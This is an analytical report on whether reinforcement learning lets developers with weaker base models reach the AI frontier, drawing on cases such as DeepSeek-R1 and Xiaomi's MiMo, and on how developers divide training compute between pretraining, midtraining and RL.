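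Loss on code can fall just because a developer puts more code into pretraining. Pachocki himself warns that code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The same objection could apply in a milder form to 2026 if OpenAI shifted its data towards programming as coding agents became its main business. Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of loss because their models had learned from different datasets, and they considered a comparison on any fixed text unfair.

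Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the pattern is purely an artefact. It uses a different measurement and also shows little change from mid-2024 to early 2025, followed by a steep fall in 2026. The two companies are unlikely to have made the same measurement error, though both could have increased their share of code at the same time.

The hardest problem is that nearly everything improved together. Among the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards in the table, ranking by loss gives almost the same order as ranking by capability, with a rank correlation of about −0.96. The only exception is the August internal model, which had lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. Ranking by date works about as well, so the correlation is not strong evidence for loss as a predictor. Newer models had better bases, more RL and more help from earlier models, and seven data points are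 too few to separate these effects.

Pachocki's evidence from mathematics has the same weakness. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But a new base model usually comes with new post-training, which could also explain the breakthroughs. OpenAI could find out which mattered by applying the same RL to an older base model and giving both models the same problems.

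Microsoft has made a comparison of this kind possible across companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, and said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If none of the test code was in Microsoft's training data, and if loss on code is a fair measure of the two base models, any large difference between the finished models would have to come mainly from what each company did after pretraining.

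## Have developers with weaker base models caught up through RL?

One clear example would refute the claim that nobody can reach the frontier from a weak base. It would have to be a developer whose base model was clearly weaker than its rivals', who used RL to bring the finished model to the frontier of its day, and who didn't distil from a stronger model. Comparing Microsoft with OpenAI can't show whether RL makes up for a worse start, because Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has about the same loss as one of OpenAI's base models.

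Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a common scale for several of the cases, though not for their base models.

| Model | Released | Index | A leading model at the time | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 130.6 | o1: 142.8 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | o3: 147.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | o3: 147.3 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
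| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro: 153.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7 | – |

The scores are uncertain by several points (Grok 4's range is 144.4 to 154.3), so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### DeepSeek-R1 against o1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. It trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*), which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, this took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

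DeepSeek's base model took little compute to train, but it doesn't seem to have been weak. OpenAI probably built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o, so comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek's V3 chat model gives a rough idea of how strong each company's base model was before RL.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
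| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 32.9% | 36.2% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider (code editing) | 16.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on everything here except factual recall. Some of that lead may come from V3's post-training, but the untuned base model scored 15.6 percent on AIME 2024 at the start of RL, which was higher than the released GPT-4o's score.

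The RL was cheap. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with RL alone, using 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1 then went through further rounds of SFT and RL. The total came to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That covers the final runs and creating the SFT data, but not pretraining or the earlier experiments.

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but trailed it in science and code editing. The gap was widest in factual recall, where R1 also scored below GPT-4o. This fits the evidence on facts and skills, since RL adds very few facts to those the base model has stored.

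The frontier had also moved by then, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but didn't catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is consistent with R1 being strongest on exam-style problems.

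R1-Zero received no worked solutions during RL, so any distillation from other models could only have happened during pretraining. Guo and colleagues say they deliberately used no synthetic data in pretraining, but they acknowledge that some web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. It reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The base model's training data can't have included o1's reasoning, though it could still have included answers from older OpenAI models.

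Contamination is a smaller worry. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared any run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but this filter doesn't catch paraphrases. V3's data ended in July 2024, so it could include paraphrased questions from AIME 2024, which took place earlier. The Chinese olympiad CNMO 2024 took place after the data ended, and R1 scored 78.8 percent on it, compared with 43.2 percent for V3, so leaked questions can't explain most of the improvement.

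### The same RL on a smaller base

DeepSeek also ran nearly the same RL on a base model that really was weaker, which is a better test than R1 itself. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps with 512 rollouts each, about as many as R1-Zero. Separately, they fine-tuned the same base on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by R1-series models.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
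|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation into Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| RL on DeepSeek-V3-Base (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Full training of DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

With similar RL, the smaller base finished 31 points behind R1-Zero on AIME and 21 behind on GPQA. Part of the AIME gap may come from different output limits. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, and R1-Zero's score jumped, while the smaller model's limit stayed at about 33,000.

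Qwen2.5-32B, the weaker base, probably got at least as much pretraining compute as V3-Base. Epoch AI estimates that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version on as many tokens, it used about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3-Base took. Qwen2.5-32B and V3-Base use similar numbers of parameters for each token, but V3-Base has about 20 times as many in total, and the companies used different data. Pretraining compute alone would have been a poor predictor of which base could reach a higher level through RL.

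Distillation did much better than RL for the smaller model and used less training data. The distillation examples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, which the model trained on two or three times, while RL used more than five million rollouts. Distillation closed 78 percent of the gap between the RL-trained model and R1 on AIME but only 43 percent on GPQA, perhaps because science questions require facts that a smaller model hasn't stored.

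Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, while going beyond the existing frontier may still need stronger base models and more RL. The result also makes it harder to judge whether other developers caught up through RL. A developer with a weak base model and access to a better model's outputs has good reason to train on those outputs, so distillation will often have contributed when a weak base model catches up.

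### Small models that do well in mathematics

Before R1, DeepSeek had tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no larger than the smaller of the two, did improve. Alibaba had specialized it in mathematics, so a small model's training data seems to matter as well as its size.

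Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, designed a small model around that idea. Xiaomi reports that MiMo-7B-RL, which has 7 billion parameters, matches OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and code after SFT and RL. It credits pretraining tailored to reasoning as well as the later stages, so the result doesn't show that RL can make up for a weak base model. o1-mini was also never a frontier model. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored 63.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 7 percent on SimpleQA, while o1 scored 79.2 and 47 percent.

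A model with a high mathematics score can still be far behind on other tasks. The smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0 percent), two of the best general models of 2024. But it scored only 33.8 percent on GPQA, compared with 49.9 for GPT-4o and 65.0 for Claude, and its programming score was about half of GPT-4o's.

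### Grok 4, Composer 2 and MiMo-V2.6

xAI promoted Grok 4 in July 2025 as the result of RL on a much larger scale than before. On Epoch AI's index it drew level with o3, and it stayed near the top until GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later. So xAI did reach the frontier. It can't pass the test, though, because nothing suggests that it started from a weak base. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. If those figures are even roughly right, xAI had more compute than its rivals and no clear advantage to show for it.

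Cursor built its Composer 2 coding agent by midtraining and RL on another developer's open model with a trillion parameters. A company can therefore compete in coding agents without doing its own pretraining. But someone still had to pay to pretrain the base model, and open models of that size weren't weak by 2026. Kimi K2.5, released that January, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, above o3.

Xiaomi makes the strongest recent claim for RL. Luo Fuli, who leads its model team and is a former DeepSeek employee credited on R1, says its MiMo-V2.6 models probably involved the largest single open-source RL run so far. According to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), she described a team of a few dozen people who put all their compute into finding out how far RL can scale. Xiaomi also livestreamed the runs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning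 runs* (2026).

The result was impressive but short of the frontier. When the models came out in September 2026, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score of any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that it tied with xAI's new Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 and GPT-6 Astra scored 52.8.

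Models rank differently on other benchmarks. On Design Arena, which ranks models by design quality, 凤凰网 reports that MiMo-V2.6 came fourth for websites, ahead of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can nearly always find some task on which its model has caught up, so a broad index is a fairer test.

Xiaomi's base wasn't clearly weak, either. Xiaomi says it gave MiMo-V2-Pro, two versions before V2.6, a stronger foundation by scaling up both model size and compute. The next version, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. In Xiaomi's own tests, it came close to Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, according to The Decoder. RL may well have produced most of the improvement in V2.6, but it started from one of the larger open models.

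Xiaomi uses distillation, though not necessarily from other developers' models. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training several specialist versions of a model, some with large-scale RL, and then using them to teach a single student. The specialists assess the student's own attempts token by token, which gives it far more feedback than one reward per attempt would. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the method from Xiaomi to DeepSeek, NVIDIA and others. Because RL produced the specialists' skills, a developer that distills this way could still count as having caught up through RL. Training on a rival's outputs would rule that out, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has also done that.

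### Meta's recovery

Meta's Llama 4 Scout was about 12 points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than 3 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which is within the margin of error. No other developer here narrowed its gap by as much.

Meta replaced its base model between Scout and Muse Spark, so some of the recovery may have come from new pretraining. Other companies' models give a rough idea of how much post-training can add. The index rose 18 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss, and 9 points from DeepSeek-V3 to the updated R1. Similar gains would have taken Scout to between 140 and 149. Muse Spark scored 155, which leaves roughly 7 to 15 points of its 24.5-point gain over Scout for everything else, including new pretraining.

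That remainder probably overestimates what new pretraining contributed, because Scout was the smaller of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released and RL methods improved during the year. But other evidence suggests that Meta's pretraining changed a great deal. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a blog post by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, infers from Meta's announcement that Muse Spark's pretraining was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Meta recovered by rebuilding pretraining as well as the later stages, as someone who believed in a pretraining ceiling would have advised.

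### How far behind are open-weight models?

Individual cases can mislead, but Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models as a group lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

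This criterion is generous because an open-weight model counts as level if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months.

A second measurement gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores and found in June 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 9 points higher.

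Epoch AI thinks its figure may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

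Open-weight developers have roughly kept pace without catching up. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 13 points more than V3 had a year earlier, with only about a quarter more total training compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but it was still 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Followers could lag steadily because they learn from the leaders, either by copying published methods or by training on their models' outputs. RL from a weaker base could also produce a steady lag, so we can't tell from the lag alone which explanation is right.

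### How different are the open base models?

If some open-weight developers started from much worse base models than others, their rankings would show how much RL can overcome. Magic published the most direct comparison of base models in September 2026. It did so to advertise its own pretraining, so the figures are a vendor's claim, although another company, Fireworks, checked the results for the open models at Magic's request. The comparison measures loss per byte of text, in bits, instead of per token, which removes the differences between tokenizers.

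| Base model | Private code | Recent research papers | Worked mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Magic, about 10²³ FLOP | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

The four open models' losses on code are within 2 percent of one another. Even a difference that small can take a lot of compute: on Magic's curve, going from 0.206 to 0.202 takes about twice as much. Even so, the spread is narrow compared with the 16 percent fall in OpenAI's loss on its own code between o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

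The spread is much wider in mathematics, where Nemotron's lead over V4 Flash matches the gain from roughly ten times as much compute on Magic's curve. But the worked solutions in this test were generated by Kimi K3, a reasoning model. A base model pretrained on a lot of model-written reasoning would predict them better, so the result may partly measure how much synthetic reasoning each developer used in pretraining.

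These base models are too similar on code for the open-weight rankings to provide much evidence about weak starting points. The test depends on comparing them with closed base models, which Magic couldn't measure.

Magic also claims to have matched V4 Pro's loss on code with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. If that is true, a small company can catch up in pretraining itself through better methods and data. The tradeoff is that Magic gave less weight to subjects such as local news and facts about notable people. Magic's post compares only base models, and low loss on code and research papers doesn't establish that a finished model would be as good.

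### Does anyone pass?

None of these developers started with a weaker base model and caught up through RL. DeepSeek came closest with R1, but its base model was inexpensive rather than weak, and R1 equalled o1 only in some subjects. The clearest case of a weaker base model given comparable RL is DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, which fell well short.

The lack of developers who have caught up through RL is weaker evidence for a pretraining ceiling than it may seem, because it partly reflects how few have tried. Companies that can afford large-scale RL can usually afford good pretraining too, and for those with weak base models, distillation costs less than RL. Hardly anyone therefore has a commercial reason to try to catch up through RL alone.

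The leaders have also kept increasing their own RL, so a follower has to gain more from RL than they do to catch up. Lambert reproduces SemiAnalysis's estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, with the later quarters projected, the share going to post-training and RL rises from 5 to 55 percent, while pretraining's share falls from 67 to 7 percent. R1 appeared early in that shift, when RL for reasoning was new and a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for a competitive run.

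RL has become more expensive since then because the tasks are longer. In data Lambert shows from one day of a Microsoft training run, the median mathematics or science rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. He likens the resources needed for complete post-training at the frontier to those needed for pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was already moving beyond the means of most developers. If he is right, a developer with a weak base model can no longer use RL as a cheap substitute for better pretraining, because both stages are now expensive.

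## How to divide a training budget between the stages

A developer who can afford both pretraining and large-scale RL has to decide how much to spend on each. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measured law, but it shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that a finished model's score, apart from a constant, is

score = a × log₁₀(pretraining compute) + b × log₁₀(RL compute).

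Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds a points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points. With a fixed total, the developer should shift compute between the stages until one more unit would add as much to the score in either. One more unit of pretraining adds an amount proportional to a divided by the pretraining compute, and one more unit of RL adds an amount proportional to b divided by the RL compute. These gains are equal when

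RL's share of the total = b / (a + b).

If a is 12 and b is 4, the best share is 4/16, or 25 percent. Other splits do only slightly worse unless they are extreme.

| RL's share | Points below the best score | Extra total compute that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 82% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 25% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 14% |
| 75% | 3.8 | 73% |

The logarithms already include one kind of diminishing returns, since the hundredth unit of compute adds less than the tenth. This affects both stages equally, so it doesn't change the best split as the budget grows. The split changes only when the gain from a tenfold increase in compute falls faster in one stage than in the other. If pretraining's gain, a, drops from 12 to 6, perhaps because the developer is running short of good text, RL's best share rises to 4/10, or 40 percent. If RL's gain, b, drops from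 4 to 2 while a stays at 12, the share falls to 14 percent. If both halve, it stays at 25 percent. So evidence that pretraining is becoming less productive supports giving RL a larger share of the budget only if RL isn't losing productivity as fast.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the stages contribute separately, but the chess experiments found that models with more pretraining gained more from RL. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raises b by 1, each tenfold increase in RL compute must also raise a by 1, so this finding is not an argument for spending more on pretraining. In the example, a hundredfold increase in the total budget would raise both coefficients by about 2 and RL's best share from 25 to about 30 percent. Such an interaction moves the best split closer to half and half because the smaller coefficient grows proportionally more.

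The best share also applies to whichever resource is scarce, so a developer limited by GPU-hours should spend 25 percent of its GPU-hours on RL, even if that is a much smaller share of its FLOP. For Olmo 3 32B Think, post-training took roughly 17 times as many GPU-hours per operation as pretraining did. At that ratio, a quarter of the GPU-hours would be only about 2 percent of the FLOP.

Developers also have to decide how to divide the RL budget itself. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds that budget roughly constant and compares ways to divide it among the number and length of rollouts, the number of updates and the number of parameters trained. It also counts the compute used to evaluate rewards, which can be substantial when another neural network does the grading. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the results of RL depend on how well the training problems suit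 the base model, as well as on total compute. It recommends sampling more problems when the budget allows only a few updates, and shifting towards more rollouts per problem as the number of updates grows. The value of b therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, although it is zero on problems the model never solves, however much compute the developer uses.

The formula is also wrong at the extremes. It gives a model with no RL a score of minus infinity, though such a model can solve many problems. A developer can use it to estimate roughly how much RL to do once both stages are producing gains, but not to decide whether to do any.

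### The best split in chess

Shen and colleagues measured the trade-off between pretraining and RL at four model sizes. For each size, they started RL from checkpoints with 8 to 11 amounts of pretraining, then compared runs that used the same total compute. Runs that switched to RL earlier had more compute left for RL but started from a weaker model.

For the 20-million-parameter model, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of FLOP to use for RL rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. At small budgets, extra RL couldn't make up for starting from a weaker pretrained model. At larger budgets, the model had already learned much of what it could from pretraining, so additional compute was better used on RL.

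They then used their fitted law to estimate the results of splits they hadn't tried, for 13 model sizes and 260 budgets. As the budget grew, larger models became the best choice. The best share of the budget for RL was about 20 percent when a model with 50 million parameters became the best choice, and about 28 percent when one with 680 million did. The number of pretraining tokens stayed close to what the Chinchilla method recommends for the same pretraining compute.

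As in the invented example, a wide range of splits gave nearly the same score, so the exact figure of 28 percent matters less than the upward trend. That trend is fairly secure within the range studied, because the whole band of nearly optimal splits moved upward as the budget grew.

The form of the law helps explain the increase. In Shen and colleagues' fit, chess loss can't fall below about 0.41, however large the model or dataset. At that loss, their formula gives a score of about 68 percent after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, so better pretraining can't raise that part of the score above about 68 percent. The RL term has no such limit, so more of the gain at large budgets has to come from RL.

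The best split also depends on how people will use the model. More pretraining often did better than the same compute spent on RL when models were scored by pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 answers is correct. A developer would therefore have reason to choose a smaller RL share if users can check many answers automatically, for example by running tests on a program, than if they see a single answer.

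### Midtraining or RL?

Compute can also go to midtraining, which can target the same problems as RL and is therefore a closer substitute for RL than general pretraining is.

To compare midtraining and RL fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted RL compute into midtraining tokens. A midtraining token takes 6 operations per parameter and a rollout token takes 10, so each rollout token counts as 5/3 of a midtraining token. With six rollouts per problem and 2,048 tokens per rollout, training on one RL problem takes about as much compute as 20,000 midtraining tokens. This probably overstates RL compute somewhat, because 2,048 was the maximum length of a problem and its solution together.

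Zhang and colleagues started with a base model that had learned arithmetic word problems with up to 10 operations. They then used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations for both midtraining and RL. They gave RL 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the compute, and repeated the comparison at total budgets equivalent to between 1 billion and 20 billion midtraining tokens.

| Goal | Best RL share |
|---|---|
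| Solve problems with 11–14 operations on the first attempt | 20% |
| Solve problems with 15–20 operations on the first attempt | 80% |
| Solve problems with 15–20 operations in any of 128 attempts, budget of 4.2 billion tokens | 80% |
| The same, budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more | 100% |

On problems like those in the training data, training mostly on worked solutions was most effective, with a little RL at the end to make the model reliable. Harder problems needed more RL. On the hardest problems, combining midtraining with RL beat RL alone, but this advantage disappeared at larger budgets when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, perhaps because the RL-only runs were then long enough to make up for the lack of midtraining.

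The pass@128 results are the reverse of the chess results, where pretraining often improved pass@16 more than RL did. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues chose RL problems just beyond what the model could do and tested it on even harder ones, so RL had plenty of room to widen the range of problems the model could solve. Their midtraining data was also unusually cheap because a program generated correct worked solutions to every problem. For hard software or research tasks, a developer has to pay experts for worked solutions or use a model that can already do the tasks. Where such solutions are scarce, the best RL share would be higher than a comparison of FLOP suggests.

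### Why the best RL share might eventually fall

Chess suggests that RL should take a growing share as budgets increase. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, reach a different conclusion from a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. (This is Nishil Patel of University College London, not Dwarkesh Patel.)

In their system, pretraining teaches a simple network which directions in noisy data carry useful information. A second network then uses those fixed features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT provides a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In RL, the network gets a reward only if all the decisions in the series are right. Random guessing on six decisions earns a reward about once in 64 attempts, so RL starts slowly. A period of SFT beforehand shortens the wait. Patel and colleagues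 saw the same effect in OLMo 2 1B, a real language model, on GSM8K. With RL alone, rewards initially stayed near zero, while models that had first been through SFT improved sooner.

Optimizing all three stages together gave pretraining the largest share of the compute. RL's share rose at first as the budget grew, then fell.

Pretraining's share is large partly because the compute calculation assumes 1,000 passes over the pretraining data, while SFT and RL use each example once. With fewer passes, pretraining's share would probably be smaller. The rise and fall of RL's share is more informative, and two differences from the chess study help explain it.

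SFT uses compute that could otherwise go to RL. Shen and colleagues used the same SFT recipe throughout, so any compute they didn't use for pretraining went to RL. In the analytical model, longer SFT also improves the level that RL eventually reaches, so it is still worthwhile at large budgets. The best split between SFT and RL depends heavily on the quality of the labels. When all the labels are correct, SFT is the better use of fine-tuning compute, and RL's best share grows as more of them are wrong.

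Pretraining also sets a minimum error that neither SFT nor RL can remove. In the paper's main settings, the minimum error per decision is roughly 3.2 percent divided by the square root of α, the number of pretraining examples per dimension of the data. When α is 4, the minimum is about 1.6 percent, so even a perfectly fine-tuned model would get all six decisions right only about 91 percent of the time. Raising α to 16 halves the minimum error and lifts that figure to about 95 percent. As RL approaches the limit, b in the invented formula falls towards zero because further RL adds almost nothing, and the developer has to improve pretraining to make progress.

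The two studies are compatible because Shen and colleagues fitted their law to RL runs that were still improving. Their smallest models, which they trained long enough to estimate a limit, had higher limits with more pretraining. That supports the idea that pretraining constrains the result, but not the formula that Patel and colleagues derive. It seems reasonable to expect RL's best share of the budget to rise while RL is far from levelling off and to stop rising as it gets close. Neither study shows at what budget the share would stop rising for a frontier model.

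The analytical model also understates how much compute RL needs. It counts an episode of RL as equal to an episode of SFT, but RL on a language model has to generate several rollouts for each problem. But Patel and colleagues leave out the cost of obtaining good labels, so they understate the cost of SFT too.

### Planning for repeated attempts

The budgets so far cover only training. A developer who expects users to run a model many times on each problem also has to budget for those attempts, which can change which model it should pretrain.

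*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with separate compute budgets for pretraining and for use. The compute for use is 2 × parameters × attempts for each token generated, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. The paper combines the Chinchilla formula for loss with an estimate of how success rises with the number of attempts, and fits the combined formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

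The best results came from much smaller models trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best conventional model had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3 percent of the problems. A model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9 percent with the same pretraining compute and the same inference budget. By the standard formula, it had trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. Within that inference budget, it could make 27 attempts at each problem, compared with about two for the larger model.

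The smaller models also did better on the other seven tests, and on the three tests where Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models, although fine-tuning moved the best models slightly closer to the Chinchilla recommendation. Shen and colleagues found no shift away from that recommendation, but they optimized pass@1 and didn't count the compute needed to run the model.

This evidence is at most suggestive for reasoning models. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues didn't test RL. Their measure also depends on someone recognizing the right answer among 27, which is possible for a program with tests but not for most questions people ask. And a very small model may never succeed at a hard task, however many attempts it gets.

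The same reasoning could apply within RL, where a smaller model would let a developer generate more rollouts with the same compute, but DeepSeek's early failures with small models are a reason for caution.

RL can also make a model worse at using additional compute. Developers usually cap the length of each RL rollout, partly to save money. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-4B on the DeepScaleR dataset with a cap of about 8,000 tokens raised its average accuracy on AIME problems by 41.3 percentage points when the test used the same cap. But when the test allowed 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 22.3 points lower than it had before RL.

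The paper attributes this loss to rollouts that ran out of tokens before finishing. When many rollouts are cut off, as happens on hard problems, the model learns to treat the token cap as a fixed limit and stops benefiting from longer reasoning. Training on simpler problems preserved more of that ability. A developer who keeps rollouts short to reduce RL compute could therefore end up with a model that gives good quick answers for the compute used but does poorly on problems that need long ones. Any comparison of training splits that tests the models at only one output length would miss this.

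### When the stages overlap

All these calculations assume that one stage ends before the next begins. Developers increasingly overlap the stages, which makes RL's share of the budget harder to define and to optimize.

The simplest way is to put reasoning data into pretraining. Zhang and colleagues fixed the pretraining budget at 10 billion tokens and varied the share of harder problems, those with 8 to 10 operations. A larger share gave better results both before and after RL, but RL added the most when the share was moderate. At 20 percent, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. At larger shares, RL added less because the model started out better.

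The change used no additional compute, but it altered how much RL improved the model. A developer who measured the gains from RL and then improved its pretraining data would have to measure them again. It should also judge a data mix by the finished model's performance rather than by the gain from RL, which can be large because pretraining left out something useful. Zhang and colleagues connect this kind of result to the "frontloading" principle of Akter and colleagues (2025), who argue for adding structured reasoning data early so that later stages can build on it.

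RL can also start before pretraining ends. Shen and colleagues point to recent work on RL during pretraining, and suggest that a fixed sequence of two stages may not be the best use of compute. In their own results, though, RL gained little when it started from weakly pretrained models. Alternating between the stages might avoid some of that problem, because further pretraining would strengthen the model between periods of RL, but they didn't test this.

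*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a unified method that can mix midtraining data into the RL updates. To compare it with training in separate stages, the paper counts all compute used after the shared pretraining: any midtraining before RL, the generation of rollouts, the updates, and the extra data mixed into them. On puzzles that tested generalization, unified training gave the best accuracy and coverage at almost every compute budget. This is promising, but the puzzles have a narrow structure, and the method might do less for a model that has to learn many kinds of task.

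In a unified run, part of an update may come from imitating text and part from rewards. A developer can still report the total compute, but RL's share depends on how they divide each update's compute between the two. RL's share is also unclear when a developer pretrains a new model on an older model's successful rollouts. Generating those rollouts may have taken a lot of RL compute, but the developer would count only ordinary next-token training for the new model.

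### What developers disclose

The available figures range from less than 1 percent to nearly 90 percent, largely because they measure different things. In the table, post-training includes RL and some other stages, except in the first row. The percentages exclude compute used for other purposes.

| Model or companies | Period | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining and post-training combined |
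|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 2025 | FLOP for tokens in RL updates | about 0.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 2025 | GPU-hours for the model's own post-training | about 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | GPU-hours for final RL and SFT runs and for creating SFT data | about 5%, partly estimated |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Early 2024 | SemiAnalysis's estimate of compute for post-training and RL | about 7% |
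| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Late 2026 | The same, partly projected | about 89% |

Only the Olmo figures are based on detailed disclosures about both stages. DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's post-training, and the percentage here assumes that its GPUs averaged 350 trillion operations a second during pretraining. An outside firm estimated the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The loss and compute figures that the two companies published in late 2026 don't divide training compute by stage.

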